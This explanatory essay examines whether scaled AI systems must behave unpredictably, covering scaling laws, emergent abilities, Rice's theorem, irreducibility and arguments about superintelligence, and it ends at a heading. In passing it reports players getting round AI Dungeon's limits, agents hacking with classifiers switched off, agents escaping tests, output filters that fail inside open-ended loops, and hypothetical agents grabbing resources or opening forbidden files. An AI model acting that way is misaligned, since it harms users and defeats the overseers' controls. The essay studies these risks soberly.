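# Whether unpredictable behaviour in scaled AI systems is unavoidable

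## What does it mean to say that an AI system's behaviour is unpredictable?

An AI system's behaviour is unpredictable when it is difficult to know in advance what the system will be able to do and what it will actually do. People complain of this most about large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Some developers, critics and theorists also claim that scaling, which means making a model more capable by using more parameters, data or computing power in training, will inevitably produce some behaviour that developers cannot foresee. If they are right, that affects how far developers can be held responsible for the harm their systems do. But "unpredictable" has several meanings, some plainly true of today's models and others plainly false, and it is easy to argue for one meaning and then draw a conclusion that relies on another.

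### How a large model is made

Most of the difficulty in predicting an AI system's behaviour starts with how developers build it. Whereas an ordinary program is a list of instructions that somebody wrote, a large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. The training program takes text from an enormous collection, has the model guess the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. These adjustments reduce the training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training data. The available computing power limits the model's size and how much text it can train on.

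An explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a new model's abilities as "discovered, not designed", because programmers choose the learning procedure but don't enter facts or skills by hand. The explainer points out that they never tell a model that apples grow on trees or that the verb "bring" needs an object, though a trained model will have learned both. Training produces billions of numbers that look about as random as the ones it started with. People cannot tell from these numbers whether the model can write a sonnet or find a security hole, so they have to ask it to try.

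After the initial training, developers have the model produce answers, score them (with human raters, another model, or an automatic check such as whether a program runs) and adjust the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This training by reward does much to turn a text predictor into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks on a computer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, rather than from size alone. This makes forecasting harder, because forecasters' best tool covers only the initial training.

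### What the scaling law predicts

The tool is the scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts training loss from model size, data or computing power. The best-known version is the work of Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted one equation to the final losses:

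L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of training text. E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, because the start of a sentence doesn't always determine how it will continue. Scaling cannot reduce the loss below E. A/N^a is the added loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^b is the added loss from training on only D tokens. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as the model and its data grow.

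*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) later refitted the equation to data extracted from one of the original graphs, and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, each penalty comes to about 0.08 and the loss to about 1.97. Making both quantities ten times larger takes roughly a hundred times the computing power and lowers the loss to about 1.89. Loss here is in natural-log units, so the smaller model's uncertainty about the next token is equivalent to a choice among about 7.2 equally likely options, and the larger model's to a choice among about 6.6.

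The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training text. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so a bigger model must be trained on less text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that minimising the loss at fixed compute C gives a best ratio of tokens to parameters that grows as C^((a−b)/(a+b)). Since a and b are nearly equal, the ratio stays around 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their own version of this result on the compute used to train Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. They predicted, before building the new model, that the same compute would be better used on one a quarter of the size with about four times the text. The model they then built, Chinchilla, beat Gopher across a large range of tests.

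Still, we can't tell from a loss of 1.89 whether the larger model can do arithmetic or will make things up. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but the researchers learned this by testing it, not from its loss. The formula also has no term for training by reward.

Even the loss forecast is less reliable than its reputation suggests. Besiroglu and colleagues showed that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and that the published error margins were so narrow that they would have required around 600,000 training runs. The original unrounded constants give losses of 1.92 and 1.81 for the two models in the example above. For the larger model, this fit therefore differs from the one used above by about 0.08, nearly as much as the entire improvement the formula is supposed to forecast. The old constants still appear in work such as *Agentic Large Language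 Models* (2026).

### What there is to predict, and when

The gap between loss and everything else is the subject of Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, the paper from which much of the later talk of unavoidable surprise descends. The authors worked at the AI company Anthropic, and Dario Amodei, its chief executive, was one of them. Their thesis was that large models combine a highly predictable loss with specific abilities, inputs and outputs that nobody can predict ahead of time. They compared this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to forecast than a given day. Their examples cover five different things that one might try to predict:

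- The average loss, which fell along a nearly straight line (on logarithmic scales) over several orders of magnitude.
- A benchmark score, meaning the average over a fixed set of test questions. Versions of Gopher with under 6 billion parameters scored below 30% on MMLU, where guessing earns 25%. The full-sized model scored 60%.
- A particular ability, meaning what a system can do when it is asked and tries. Versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. At 13 billion parameters the figure was 8%, and at 175 billion it was 80%.
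- A tendency, meaning what a system is inclined to do in a given kind of situation, whatever it is able to do. The share of rude or disrespectful language in generated text went up with model size.
- A single output. The researchers asked an assistant to say something offensive, and it replied with a list of offences by other AI systems, got some of the details wrong, and then questioned the authority of the person who asked whether the list was correct.

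Prediction mostly gets harder going down the list, but the rude language is an exception. It rose smoothly, so anyone who had measured it in small models could have extrapolated to large ones. Ganguli and colleagues found a similar trend when they had models predict which criminal defendants would reoffend, a task they think language models should not be used for. The models wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and above about 12 billion parameters this disparity grew smoothly with size. In the largest model, when the prompt mentioned race, the rate of these errors was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Anyone watching for this trend could have anticipated it, but it was easy to miss that a text predictor could do the task at all.

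The sudden jumps may also be less sudden than they appear. The MMLU comparison spans a nearly fifty-fold increase in model size, so scores could have risen gradually within that range. Researchers call abilities like three-digit addition "emergent" when smaller models lack them, larger models have them, and extrapolating from the smaller models does not predict them. Critics attribute much of the suddenness to all-or-nothing scoring.

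Predictability also depends on when the prediction is made. Before training, a forecaster has only smaller models and a formula for extrapolating from them. Before release, developers are in a far better position because they can test the model itself, but CSET notes that although a test can show that an ability is present, it generally cannot show that one is absent. For example, users found that asking some already trained models to "think step by step" made them much better at mathematics, so any earlier tests had underestimated their mathematical ability. During use, the task is only to predict whether the model will answer a particular person's request well. A developer can try to judge this before the model runs, or check the output before anyone acts on it. Checking the output is easier, as *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes, though cost, safety or privacy can rule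 it out.

The same paper illustrates how an unreliable system can still be predictable. It describes six hypothetical self-driving systems, each with the same average performance of 62.5%. One fails almost entirely because of winding roads, so its owner can avoid using it on them. Another's failures follow no simple pattern of bends or fog, so its owner can't safely plan around them. Users also don't want every output to be predictable, since a model would be of little use to them if they could write down all its answers beforehand.

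### Three strengths of the claim

When a developer says that a model's harmful behaviour was unpredictable, the weakest thing this could mean is that it was unforeseen, meaning that the people responsible did not predict it. For example, the makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game, adapted GPT-3 to run it, and players worked out how to make the game discuss any topic, which gave them a back door to the full model. Testers trying to break the game would probably have found this in an afternoon.

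On a stronger reading, behaviour is unpredictable if nobody could have foreseen it using present methods and reasonable resources. CSET describes an experiment by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to test whether a language model helps people plan a biological attack. Groups of researchers, some with a model and some without, spent hundreds of hours devising and scoring plans. The model did not seem to help. Designing and carrying out the trials took almost a year after the release of GPT-4. A developer could run similar trials before every release for every dangerous ability it can think of, but this would take enormous resources and still miss abilities nobody had thought of.

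The strongest reading is that the behaviour was unforeseeable in principle, beyond prediction by any method, whatever effort anyone spends. A clean example is a truly random choice. If a model gives one word a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, and a physical random process picks between them, the best possible forecaster can state those odds and can do no better. (Most software uses a deterministic program to imitate randomness, so even here somebody with a copy of the model and the program's starting number could often replay the choice.)

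The formal definition in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* helps to distinguish these readings. It defines unpredictability as the lowest average error that any predictor within a given budget could achieve, so it does not depend on what one developer failed to notice. A larger budget or a better method makes the same system more predictable, even though the system has not changed. If the predictor has no limits, the error falls to zero for a fully deterministic system, but for the 70/30 choice the squared error cannot fall below 0.21.

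Nearly all the evidence so far concerns the two weaker readings. People's surprise at three-digit addition shows that they did not predict it, and perhaps that they had no good way to, but it cannot show that no way exists. Ganguli and colleagues wrote flatly that specific abilities "can't be predicted ahead of time", but they are unlikely to have meant that prediction is impossible in principle. Anthropic's *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), a policy memo on the same research, recommends work to understand abrupt jumps in capabilities, which would have little point if the jumps could never be predicted.

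### From surprising abilities to an inevitable incident

Later statements of the claim were often milder. The 2022 memo said that developers cannot say precisely what new behaviours will emerge as they scale up. CSET's explainer, written a year or two later, called unexpected developments "neither magical nor inexplicable" and attributed them to our limited ability to predict. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that new capabilities "sometimes emerge unpredictably". Computer Weekly, a British trade publication, quoted their report as also saying that the way models acquire capabilities and behave is "often difficult to predict, even for developers".

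By the autumn the language was much stronger. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported for the news site Axios on 9 October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately rehearsing for the public and political backlash after a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or power and water. She wrote that many top AI researchers and executives believe a major incident is inevitable, and that many insiders expected one within six to twelve months. But an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company runs preparedness exercises on a range of scenarios, and that these "are not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment.

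Curi names nobody who holds that an incident is inevitable. Her article links the phrase to an earlier Axios story, *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), which is poor evidence of inevitability because it reports only a disputed warning about what could happen. Amodei warns that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months, and several security specialists doubt it. One calls the idea "far-fetched", and others point to the computing power that such a swarm would need. Sabin adds that the OpenAI agents whose hacking seems to have prompted the warning were in a test with their safety classifiers switched off.

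The subject has also changed since 2022, when Ganguli and colleagues wrote about what a model turns out to be able to do. Curi's "incident" covers both agents that escape from a test and a criminal who finds an unexpected use for a model that is working as designed. Insiders who expect an incident within the year, and rehearse for it, have foreseen its general kind, even if they cannot name the day, the model or the target. So the executives' pessimism, however well founded, does little to support the idea that scaling must produce behaviour nobody can foresee. The case for that idea comes from theorists, who appeal to the limits of computation or, like the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to the difficulty of predicting anything smarter than oneself.

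## Do the limits of computation make AI behaviour unforeseeable?

The argument from computation starts with a result that the British mathematician Alan Turing proved in 1936. Some programs eventually stop, such as one that counts down from ten, while others run forever, such as one that counts upwards without limit. The halting problem is to find a single procedure that always answers correctly, for any program and any input, whether the program will stop. Running the program isn't enough, because a program that is still going after a year might stop the next day. Turing proved that no such procedure exists.

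### A program that does the opposite

The proof assumes that the procedure exists and derives a contradiction.

1. Suppose that somebody has written the procedure, and call it Checker. It reads the text of a program and an input, answers "stops" or "runs forever", and is never wrong.
2. Use Checker to write another program, called Contrary. Contrary reads the text of a program and asks Checker what that program would do with its own text as input. If Checker answers "stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If Checker answers "runs forever", Contrary stops.
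3. Now run Contrary on its own text. If Checker answers "stops", Contrary loops forever. If Checker answers "runs forever", Contrary stops. Checker is wrong either way, so the procedure in step 1 cannot exist.

Contrary is deterministic and not especially complicated. It defeats Checker only because it receives Checker's prediction before it acts. A different checker might predict Contrary correctly, but a programmer could then write a new Contrary to defeat that checker too.

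In 1953 the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from stopping to almost everything else programs do. He proved that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property. Rice's theorem covers only behaviour, so it doesn't apply to the length of a program's text, which anyone can find by counting.

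Harm is one such property. Suppose somebody has a procedure that decides, for every program, whether it will ever cause harm. For any program P and input x, we can write a new program that first runs P on x in a simulation, where P can't affect anything outside, and then does something harmful, such as deleting a hospital's records. The new program reaches the deletion only if P stops on x. By deciding whether the new program will ever cause harm, the procedure would therefore also decide whether P stops on x. Since P and x could be anything, this would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So no such procedure exists.

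### What people conclude about AI

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, surveyed several dozen impossibility theorems and sorted them by the kind of obstacle involved. They put Rice's theorem among the limits on deduction, meaning limits on what anyone can establish with certainty, and called it an "ideal tool" for proving further limits on AI, "within its assumptions". They concluded that limits of this kind rule out 100% guarantees of security. (They class the unpredictability of superhuman AI differently, as a limit on learning from finite experience, and it needs an argument of its own.)

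In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that any AGI, a hypothetical system with abilities as general as a person's, must be able to carry out any computation, so Rice's theorem applies to it. He concludes that no method of verifying its alignment, meaning that it behaves as people intend, could be always right, able to settle every case, and fast all at once. He adds that if the system can rewrite itself, no algorithm can tell in advance whether a safe version will still be safe after the next rewrite. He doesn't think having another AI supervise the first would help, because the supervisor would have to be just as general and would also need to be verified.

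Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the theorem but are much more hopeful. They stress that it concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers choose what they build. Engineers can start with a few parts they have proved safe and combine them only in ways proved to keep the result safe. Every system they build this way is safe, and there is no limit to how many they can build.

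Their simplest design is a filter. A judge program checks whether a model's output is acceptable, and the system replaces any output that fails with a stock reply that the judge accepts. As long as the model and the judge both always finish running, the system can never give an answer that the judge rejects, and nobody has to understand the model to prove this. Melo and colleagues admit that writing the judge is the hard part.

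### "Every program" and "this program"

Melo and colleagues are right about the logic. Rice's theorem rules out any single method that works for every program, but it doesn't follow that a particular program can't be analysed. For example, it is easy to prove that a program that prints the number 7 and stops will never delete a hospital's records. Melo and colleagues give a slightly more realistic example, a network that takes a picture and outputs the probability that it shows a cat. The network's raw output could be any number, but if the last step squeezes every number into the range from 0 to 1, the result is a valid probability for every picture.

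The theorem also rules out only a checker that always answers yes or no, not one that may answer "don't know". Such a checker would be useless if it always answered "don't know", but it can settle many cases without settling all of them. For instance, Gumbau Mezquita discusses a scheme in which the AI must attach a proof of safety to each action, and a simple checker blocks any action without a valid proof. The checker is fast and never approves an action because of a faulty proof, but the AI can't take some safe actions because their proofs are too long. So Brcic and Yampolskiy's conclusion about 100% guarantees is too strong, unless they mean that no general method can supply such a guarantee for every safe system.

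Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for certain rules of self-modification, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next rewrite will change whether it is safe. He infers that no algorithm can decide this even for a program already known to be safe, but his own example contradicts the inference. In it, a program counts as "safe" if it gives an answer to every input, and the rewrite makes it run forever on every input except 0. The rewritten program is never safe, so a program known to be safe is certain to become unsafe, and the only undecidable question is whether the current version is safe.

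The inference does hold for some other rules. Suppose a program counts as safe if it answers question 0 correctly, and each rewrite shifts the questions by one, so the new version handles question 0 as the old one handled question 1. We then can't tell from the old version's safety whether the new one is safe. But developers can choose which rewrites to allow, and Gumbau Mezquita notes that his theorem may not apply if they permit only a small, fixed set.

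He also proves that if a test checks only a finite set of inputs, and passes any system that handles them all correctly, there is a series of unsafe systems that will always pass it. The systems in the proof behave well on the test inputs and badly on all others, so whoever builds them has to know the test inputs in advance. A tester who draws inputs at random from a huge range after a system is finished would almost certainly catch it straight away. Gumbau Mezquita doesn't claim that such a series is likely to arise by accident. He grants that one fixed, finite system can be checked in principle, and that whether a real system ever fails is an empirical question.

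### The version that uses Gödel's theorem

Some theorists start from the incompleteness theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. It states that if a consistent system is rich enough for arithmetic, and a computer could list its axioms and rules, then the system can neither prove nor refute some statements in its own language. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, use this theorem and the halting problem to argue that sufficiently powerful AI will inevitably behave unpredictably, and that perfect alignment is therefore impossible.

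An earlier version, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), sets out the Gödel argument in steps. A general AI must be able to carry out any computation. It operates within some formal framework, and by Gödel's theorem some true statements cannot be proved within that framework. As the AI explores problems, it will meet such statements and have to fall back on rules of thumb or outside data, which "may lead to unpredictable outcomes". Anyone who tries to constrain the AI from outside must use another formal framework, which is also incomplete.

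This argument has several problems. A program that meets an unprovable statement need not behave erratically. It could reply "I don't know" every time, or fall back on a rule of thumb, which would make it as predictable as the rule. It's also unclear why the unprovable statements should be the ones that matter. "Given this input, this program prints this output within a million steps" is never one of them, because anyone can prove or refute it by running the program and recording the steps. Statements about what a system will do on infinitely many inputs can be unprovable, but it doesn't follow that "this system is safe" is unprovable for the particular system a developer has built. The argument also goes from saying that something "may" happen to saying that it is inevitable, with no step in between.

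The 2026 version adds a proof, based on the halting problem, that no general method can decide whether a group of AI agents will converge in their behaviour. The researchers also ran ten debates about ethics among chatbots, told some of the chatbots to be provocative, and tracked whose opinions shifted. Each debate ended after 50 comments, three repetitive turns in a row or 45 minutes. These experiments are about how easily chatbots influence each other. They don't test the theorem, and the cut-offs guaranteed that every debate would end.

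### Finite models and open-ended agents

The halting problem doesn't arise for a language model that produces a single token. The model accepts a limited number of tokens, does a limited amount of arithmetic, and returns a probability for each possible next token. This is a finite function, so somebody could in principle write out a table with one row for every possible input and check each row. Any well-defined question about the model's behaviour is therefore decidable.

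In practice the table is far too big. With 50,000 possible tokens in each of 1,000 places, there are 50,000^1,000 inputs, or about 10^4,699. Gumbau Mezquita puts the number of chess positions at around 10^44, and even that is too many for anyone to go through.

However, the number of inputs is a poor guide to how hard a question is, since one proof can cover all of them. There are about 10^2,000 pairs of thousand-digit numbers, yet mathematicians can prove in a page or so that long multiplication gives the right answer for every pair. Long multiplication is easy to reason about because somebody designed it step by step, whereas a language model's parameters come from training, which doesn't arrange them to make proofs easy.

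Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, collects results on how hard such proofs can be. For a common type of neural network, checking even simple properties is NP-complete, so in the worst case every known method takes time that grows roughly exponentially with the size of the network. The problem is harder still for a simplified version of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the memory needed can grow exponentially. Großmann is generally pessimistic about guarantees, but he points out that these are worst-case results and don't make every restricted system or every property hard to verify.

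An agent with tools and lasting memory comes closer to what Turing and Rice assumed. Turing's idealised computer has unlimited tape to write on and unlimited time. A model that saves notes to files and reads them in a later session has something like the tape, and the developer's software calls the model repeatedly in a loop that may have no fixed end. Melo and colleagues warn that putting a model in such a loop can destroy the guarantee that it will finish. The filter's guarantee is then lost too, because the judge can't assess an output that never arrives. The journal version of their paper, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), notes that some developers lengthen the loop on purpose. When the model tries to end its reasoning, their software suppresses the end marker and adds the word "Wait" so that the model keeps going.

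Their remedy is a counter that shuts the system down after a fixed number of steps. This makes questions about its behaviour decidable again, but answering them can take a lot of computation. *Free Agency and Determinism* recounts an argument by the physicist Seth Lloyd that one program can predict every decision made by decision-makers with a time limit, but in some cases it must take longer than that limit. Much as before, if a predictor always answered early enough, Contrary would still have time to do the opposite. This matters for a safety monitor that has to keep up with an agent while it works, but much less for a developer who has months before release to study what the agent does in an hour.

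The more serious difficulty with agents is that a judge program can inspect an output, but whether the output does harm depends on the world. This has little to do with the theory of computation. Großmann imagines an AI that helps a drug company optimise how two proteins interact, which seems harmless until a new pathogen appears that relies on a closely related interaction. If the developer failed to foresee this, it would be because nobody knew about the pathogen, and a perfect halting checker would not have helped.

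### Estimates instead of guarantees

Most people who ask what an AI system will do would be satisfied with a good estimate. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) claims that the impossibility results hold even if we tolerate a small error rate. For Rice's theorem, this is partly correct. "Causes harm on fewer than one in a million inputs" is itself a property of a program's behaviour, so no procedure can decide it for every program.

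But a developer can estimate the rate without deciding the question. She draws inputs at random, runs the system on each one up to a time limit, and counts the harmful results. The fraction that are harmful estimates how often the system causes harm within that limit, and the margin of error shrinks as she runs more tests. Nothing in Turing's or Rice's proof prevents this. The difficulties are statistical, such as the huge number of tests needed to detect a very rare failure, and they would remain even if she could solve the halting problem but didn't know which inputs users will send.

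Foreseeing something rarely means being certain of it. An insurer can't tell which houses will burn down next year, but can foresee that some will. Similarly, a developer who knows that an agent deletes the wrong file in about one task in 10,000 can foresee that some users will lose files, even though no one can prove which tasks will go wrong.

### Processes that somebody has to run

Another argument applies even to programs that always finish. In *A New Kind of Science*, the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram (2002) argues that many processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can predict their outcome without going through almost as many steps as the process itself. By contrast, a formula can give the position of an idealised planet a million years from now without tracing its orbit through the years in between.

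Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata, the simplest of which consist of a row of black and white cells. At each step, every cell takes a new colour that depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight colour patterns, and a rule assigns black or white to each pattern, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. Some quickly settle into a uniform row or a repeating pattern. Others keep producing patterns that look random, and a few, such as rule 110, can carry out any computation that a computer can. Questions about what will eventually happen under rule 110 can therefore be undecidable, as with the halting problem. Wolfram hypothesised from experiments that many of the random-looking rules are irreducible, but nobody has proved it.

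Wolfram also applies the idea to AI. In remarks published as *Steven Wolfram on AI Alignment*, he argued that whatever laws or constraints we place on AIs, we could not know everything that will happen: "There will always be an unexpected consequence." If an AI system is irreducible in this sense, even knowing all its parameters won't give us a quick way to work out what it will do.

Nobody knows a general shortcut for working out exactly what a large model will write, so developers have to run it to find out. This doesn't make its behaviour unforeseeable, because they can copy the model and test it on a task before anyone else uses it. Irreducibility would be a bigger obstacle to forecasts made before training, when there is no model to run, and to forecasts about a world full of users, whom nobody can copy into a test.

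Besides, people seldom need to know every detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, asked whether someone can predict an automaton's broad features without following every step. They divided the row into blocks, replaced each block with a single cell that kept only some of the information, and looked for a rule that the coarser row would follow exactly. They found one for 240 of the 256 automata.

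Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random, and it may well be irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells into threes and coloured a coarse cell black only if all three were black. The coarse row follows rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black, so any stretch of black coarse cells loses one cell at each end at every coarse step. We can therefore predict, without running the automaton, that a stretch of 100 will be gone after 50 coarse steps, or 150 steps of the original automaton, whatever the surrounding cells do.

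Rule 110 is a harder case for them. It's the only simple automaton in their study that they describe as proven to be irreducible, and they found a predictable coarse description of it. But the description only tracks a five-cell pattern that rule 110 can never produce, so the only prediction is that the pattern will not appear after the start. They admit that this is trivial. They also couldn't find any coarse description for 16 rules, including rule 30, and didn't know whether the cause was a lack of computing power or something deeper. In a longer follow-up, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they argued that almost every automaton has a coarse description at a large enough scale.

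Wolfram accepts that irreducible systems can have predictable features. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, he writes that AI might help to find "pockets" of reducibility, though he expects surprises to continue outside them. So the disagreement is mainly about whether the predictable features are the ones people care about.

Some coarse features of AI behaviour are plainly predictable, such as the average loss that the scaling law forecasts and the steady rise in rude language that Ganguli and colleagues measured. But Israeli and Goldenfeld had to accept whichever coarse features their search found. A developer who wants to know whether an agent will ever leak a password can't assume that this is predictable too, particularly if the answer depends on a single unusual input.

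### What this has to do with scaling

No general method can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it will cause harm. A developer who claims to have such a method, or a regulator who demands one, is mistaken. But the theorems do not settle whether someone can prove that a particular system is safe, estimate how often it will fail, or predict broadly how it will behave.

The result also has no special connection with scaling. Rice's theorem applied to the short programs of 1953 just as it applies to today's software. A language model with 70 billion parameters is a finite function, just like one with 70 million, so making a model larger can greatly increase the computation needed to verify it but never turns a decidable question into an undecidable one. A system comes closer to Turing's idealised computer when its developer gives it tools, lasting memory and no time limit,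 which a developer can do for a small model or choose not to do for a large one.

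## Must a system more capable than its makers surprise them?

Rice's theorem applies to programs of any capability, but another argument applies only to systems smarter than the people trying to predict them. Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unpredictability of AI* that even people who know the goals of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any person, cannot precisely and consistently predict what it will do to reach them.

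The idea is older than Yampolskiy's paper, which quotes a 1993 essay by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, about writers who tried to extrapolate technology carefully and "felt an opaque wall across the future". A novelist can tell us that a character is a genius, but has to think of every brilliant thing the character does in order to show it. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) makes the same point with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could play at least as well by making those moves.

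### The proof

Yampolskiy turns this into a short proof by contradiction.

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then she can make the same decisions herself.
3. So she is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

Even if every step holds, it follows only that she can't predict every decision, and she might still predict most of them. When a grandmaster has only one legal move, a beginner can predict it. Yudkowsky gives the example of noughts and crosses, which people can play perfectly, so even a perfect player can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategy. The argument applies only when the situation is rich enough for the smarter system to have better options than the ones we would think of.

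Step 3 also assumes that she predicts by thought alone. She could instead use a second copy of the chess program. If both copies use no randomness and search the same fixed number of positions, she can give hers the position and see which move the other will make. She can then play as well as the program, but only by using it, so this doesn't contradict the definition of superintelligence. Nor is there a contradiction if a person spends a week working out a decision that the system makes in a second. Yampolskiy could reply that running a copy isn't really prediction. Still, a developer can learn a lot from testing a copy before release, as long as she can think of the situations to test it in.

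Step 2 needs exact predictions, and Yampolskiy accepts that people may still make statistical predictions that are better than chance. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with a thought experiment. He imagines writing down his odds for each move Kasparov might make, then having a computer pick moves at random according to those odds. The odds could be sensible given his knowledge of chess, but the computer would play much worse than Kasparov because it would sometimes pick a terrible move that Yudkowsky could not rule out. So a person can give good odds on what a better mind will do without being nearly as capable.

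Yampolskiy also suggests estimating surprise as proportional to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the system. This doesn't work in general. If a program picks at random among 32 legal chess moves, even a much smarter predictor will guess its move only once in 32 tries on average. A grandmaster's moves are easier to guess, because most of the 32 are bad and a grandmaster will usually avoid them.

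### Forecasting the result without the moves

In the earlier post *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) asked what it means to believe that Kasparov is a better chess player than an ordinary grandmaster if you play too badly to tell their moves apart. You would guess the same move for both in any position. The only difference your belief makes is that you expect Kasparov to win the game.

Chess ratings put a number on this. In the Elo system, which chess federations use, a player whose rating is d points higher than the opponent's has an expected score of

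1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With a 400-point advantage this is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. That doesn't mean a 91% chance of winning, since 82 wins and 18 draws in 100 games would give the same score. A spectator who barely knows the rules can look up the two ratings and forecast that the stronger player will score about 91 points out of 100, and will seldom be wrong by more than six or so. She may not be able to forecast a single move.

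A chess player rated 800 points above an opponent has an expected score of 0.99. The result is hardest to forecast between equals and becomes easier to forecast as the gap widens, even though the spectator understands the moves no better. Yampolskiy writes that Deep Blue's developers could predict only that it would try to win, "and win it did". But it lost its first match against Kasparov, in 1996, and won the second by a single point.

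*Belief in Intelligence* gives the more everyday example of a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict any of the turns, but you can predict that you will arrive. For this you need to know that your friend wants you to catch the flight, drives and plans well enough, and knows the city. One reader objected in the comments that this is nothing special, because if you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather. The objection seems right, and it means that unpredictable steps don't require superior intelligence, since they can come from the surroundings to which the system responds.

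The chess forecast relies on a track record and knowledge of the system's goal, which a developer may not have. A chess rating summarises hundreds of games under the same rules, but a new system on a new kind of task has no rating. Programmers wrote Deep Blue's goal into it, whereas a language model gets its tendencies from training, and its developers have to find out what those tendencies are.

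The same difficulty affects the philosopher Nick Bostrom's reply to Vinge, which Yampolskiy quotes. Bostrom thinks we could predict a good deal about a world run by superintelligences, because people will create them and should be able to influence their values, which will shape that world. This is a forecast about ends, and it's only as reliable as our control over those values. The physicist Michael Nielsen replies more modestly that we can at least rule out whatever the laws of physics forbid. Neither claims to predict the steps a superintelligence would take, so Yampolskiy's proof doesn't apply to either reply.

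### When the surprising step is the harm

Besides a system's means (the moves) and its end (the win), one can try to predict whether it will respect a limit. Yudkowsky notes that a novice who can't imagine what a chess program will do on the board still knows that it won't reach out and upset the board, because it has no arm. He adds that this forecast would fail if the program could turn its circuits into a radio, get onto the internet and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. A forecast based on what a system can't reach therefore requires knowing everything it can reach. If an agent can open a password file but has been told not to, a developer needs evidence about its tendencies to predict whether it will.

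Whether surprising behaviour is harmful depends mostly on the limits on how a system can pursue its goal. In chess, surprising moves are harmless because every legal move is harmless, but outside chess a system can reach the predicted outcome by harmful means. For example, you might correctly predict that a friend will get you to the airport on time, but not that they will endanger pedestrians by driving along the pavement. Yampolskiy similarly writes that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world and that most of them are unsafe. But a system doesn't choose among paths at random, and a driver who also cares about pedestrians will avoid nearly all the unsafe ones.

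So Yampolskiy goes too far when he concludes that unpredictability will forever make "100% safe AI" impossible. Nobody can predict all of a strong chess program's moves unaided, yet the moves are harmless. His conclusion also requires that some of the actions available to the system are harmful and that it might take them. An agent with access to the internet and a bank account obviously has harmful actions available, but whether it might take them depends on the agent.

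A developer could ask the system for its plan in advance. This would often help, but Yudkowsky describes a case in which it wouldn't. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house wouldn't recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because they wouldn't know the physics that makes it work. Similarly, a reviewer could approve a harmful plan because she doesn't know the fact that makes it harmful.

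On the other hand, some means may be predictable in kind. Yampolskiy holds that sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same intermediate goals whatever they ultimately want. Money and computing power, for example, are useful for almost anything. Trying to acquire resources that nobody offered is one of the most worrying kinds of behaviour. If Yampolskiy is right, a developer who gives such an agent an ambitious task can foresee that it may do this, even if she can't foresee how.

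### Forecasting whether the system will succeed

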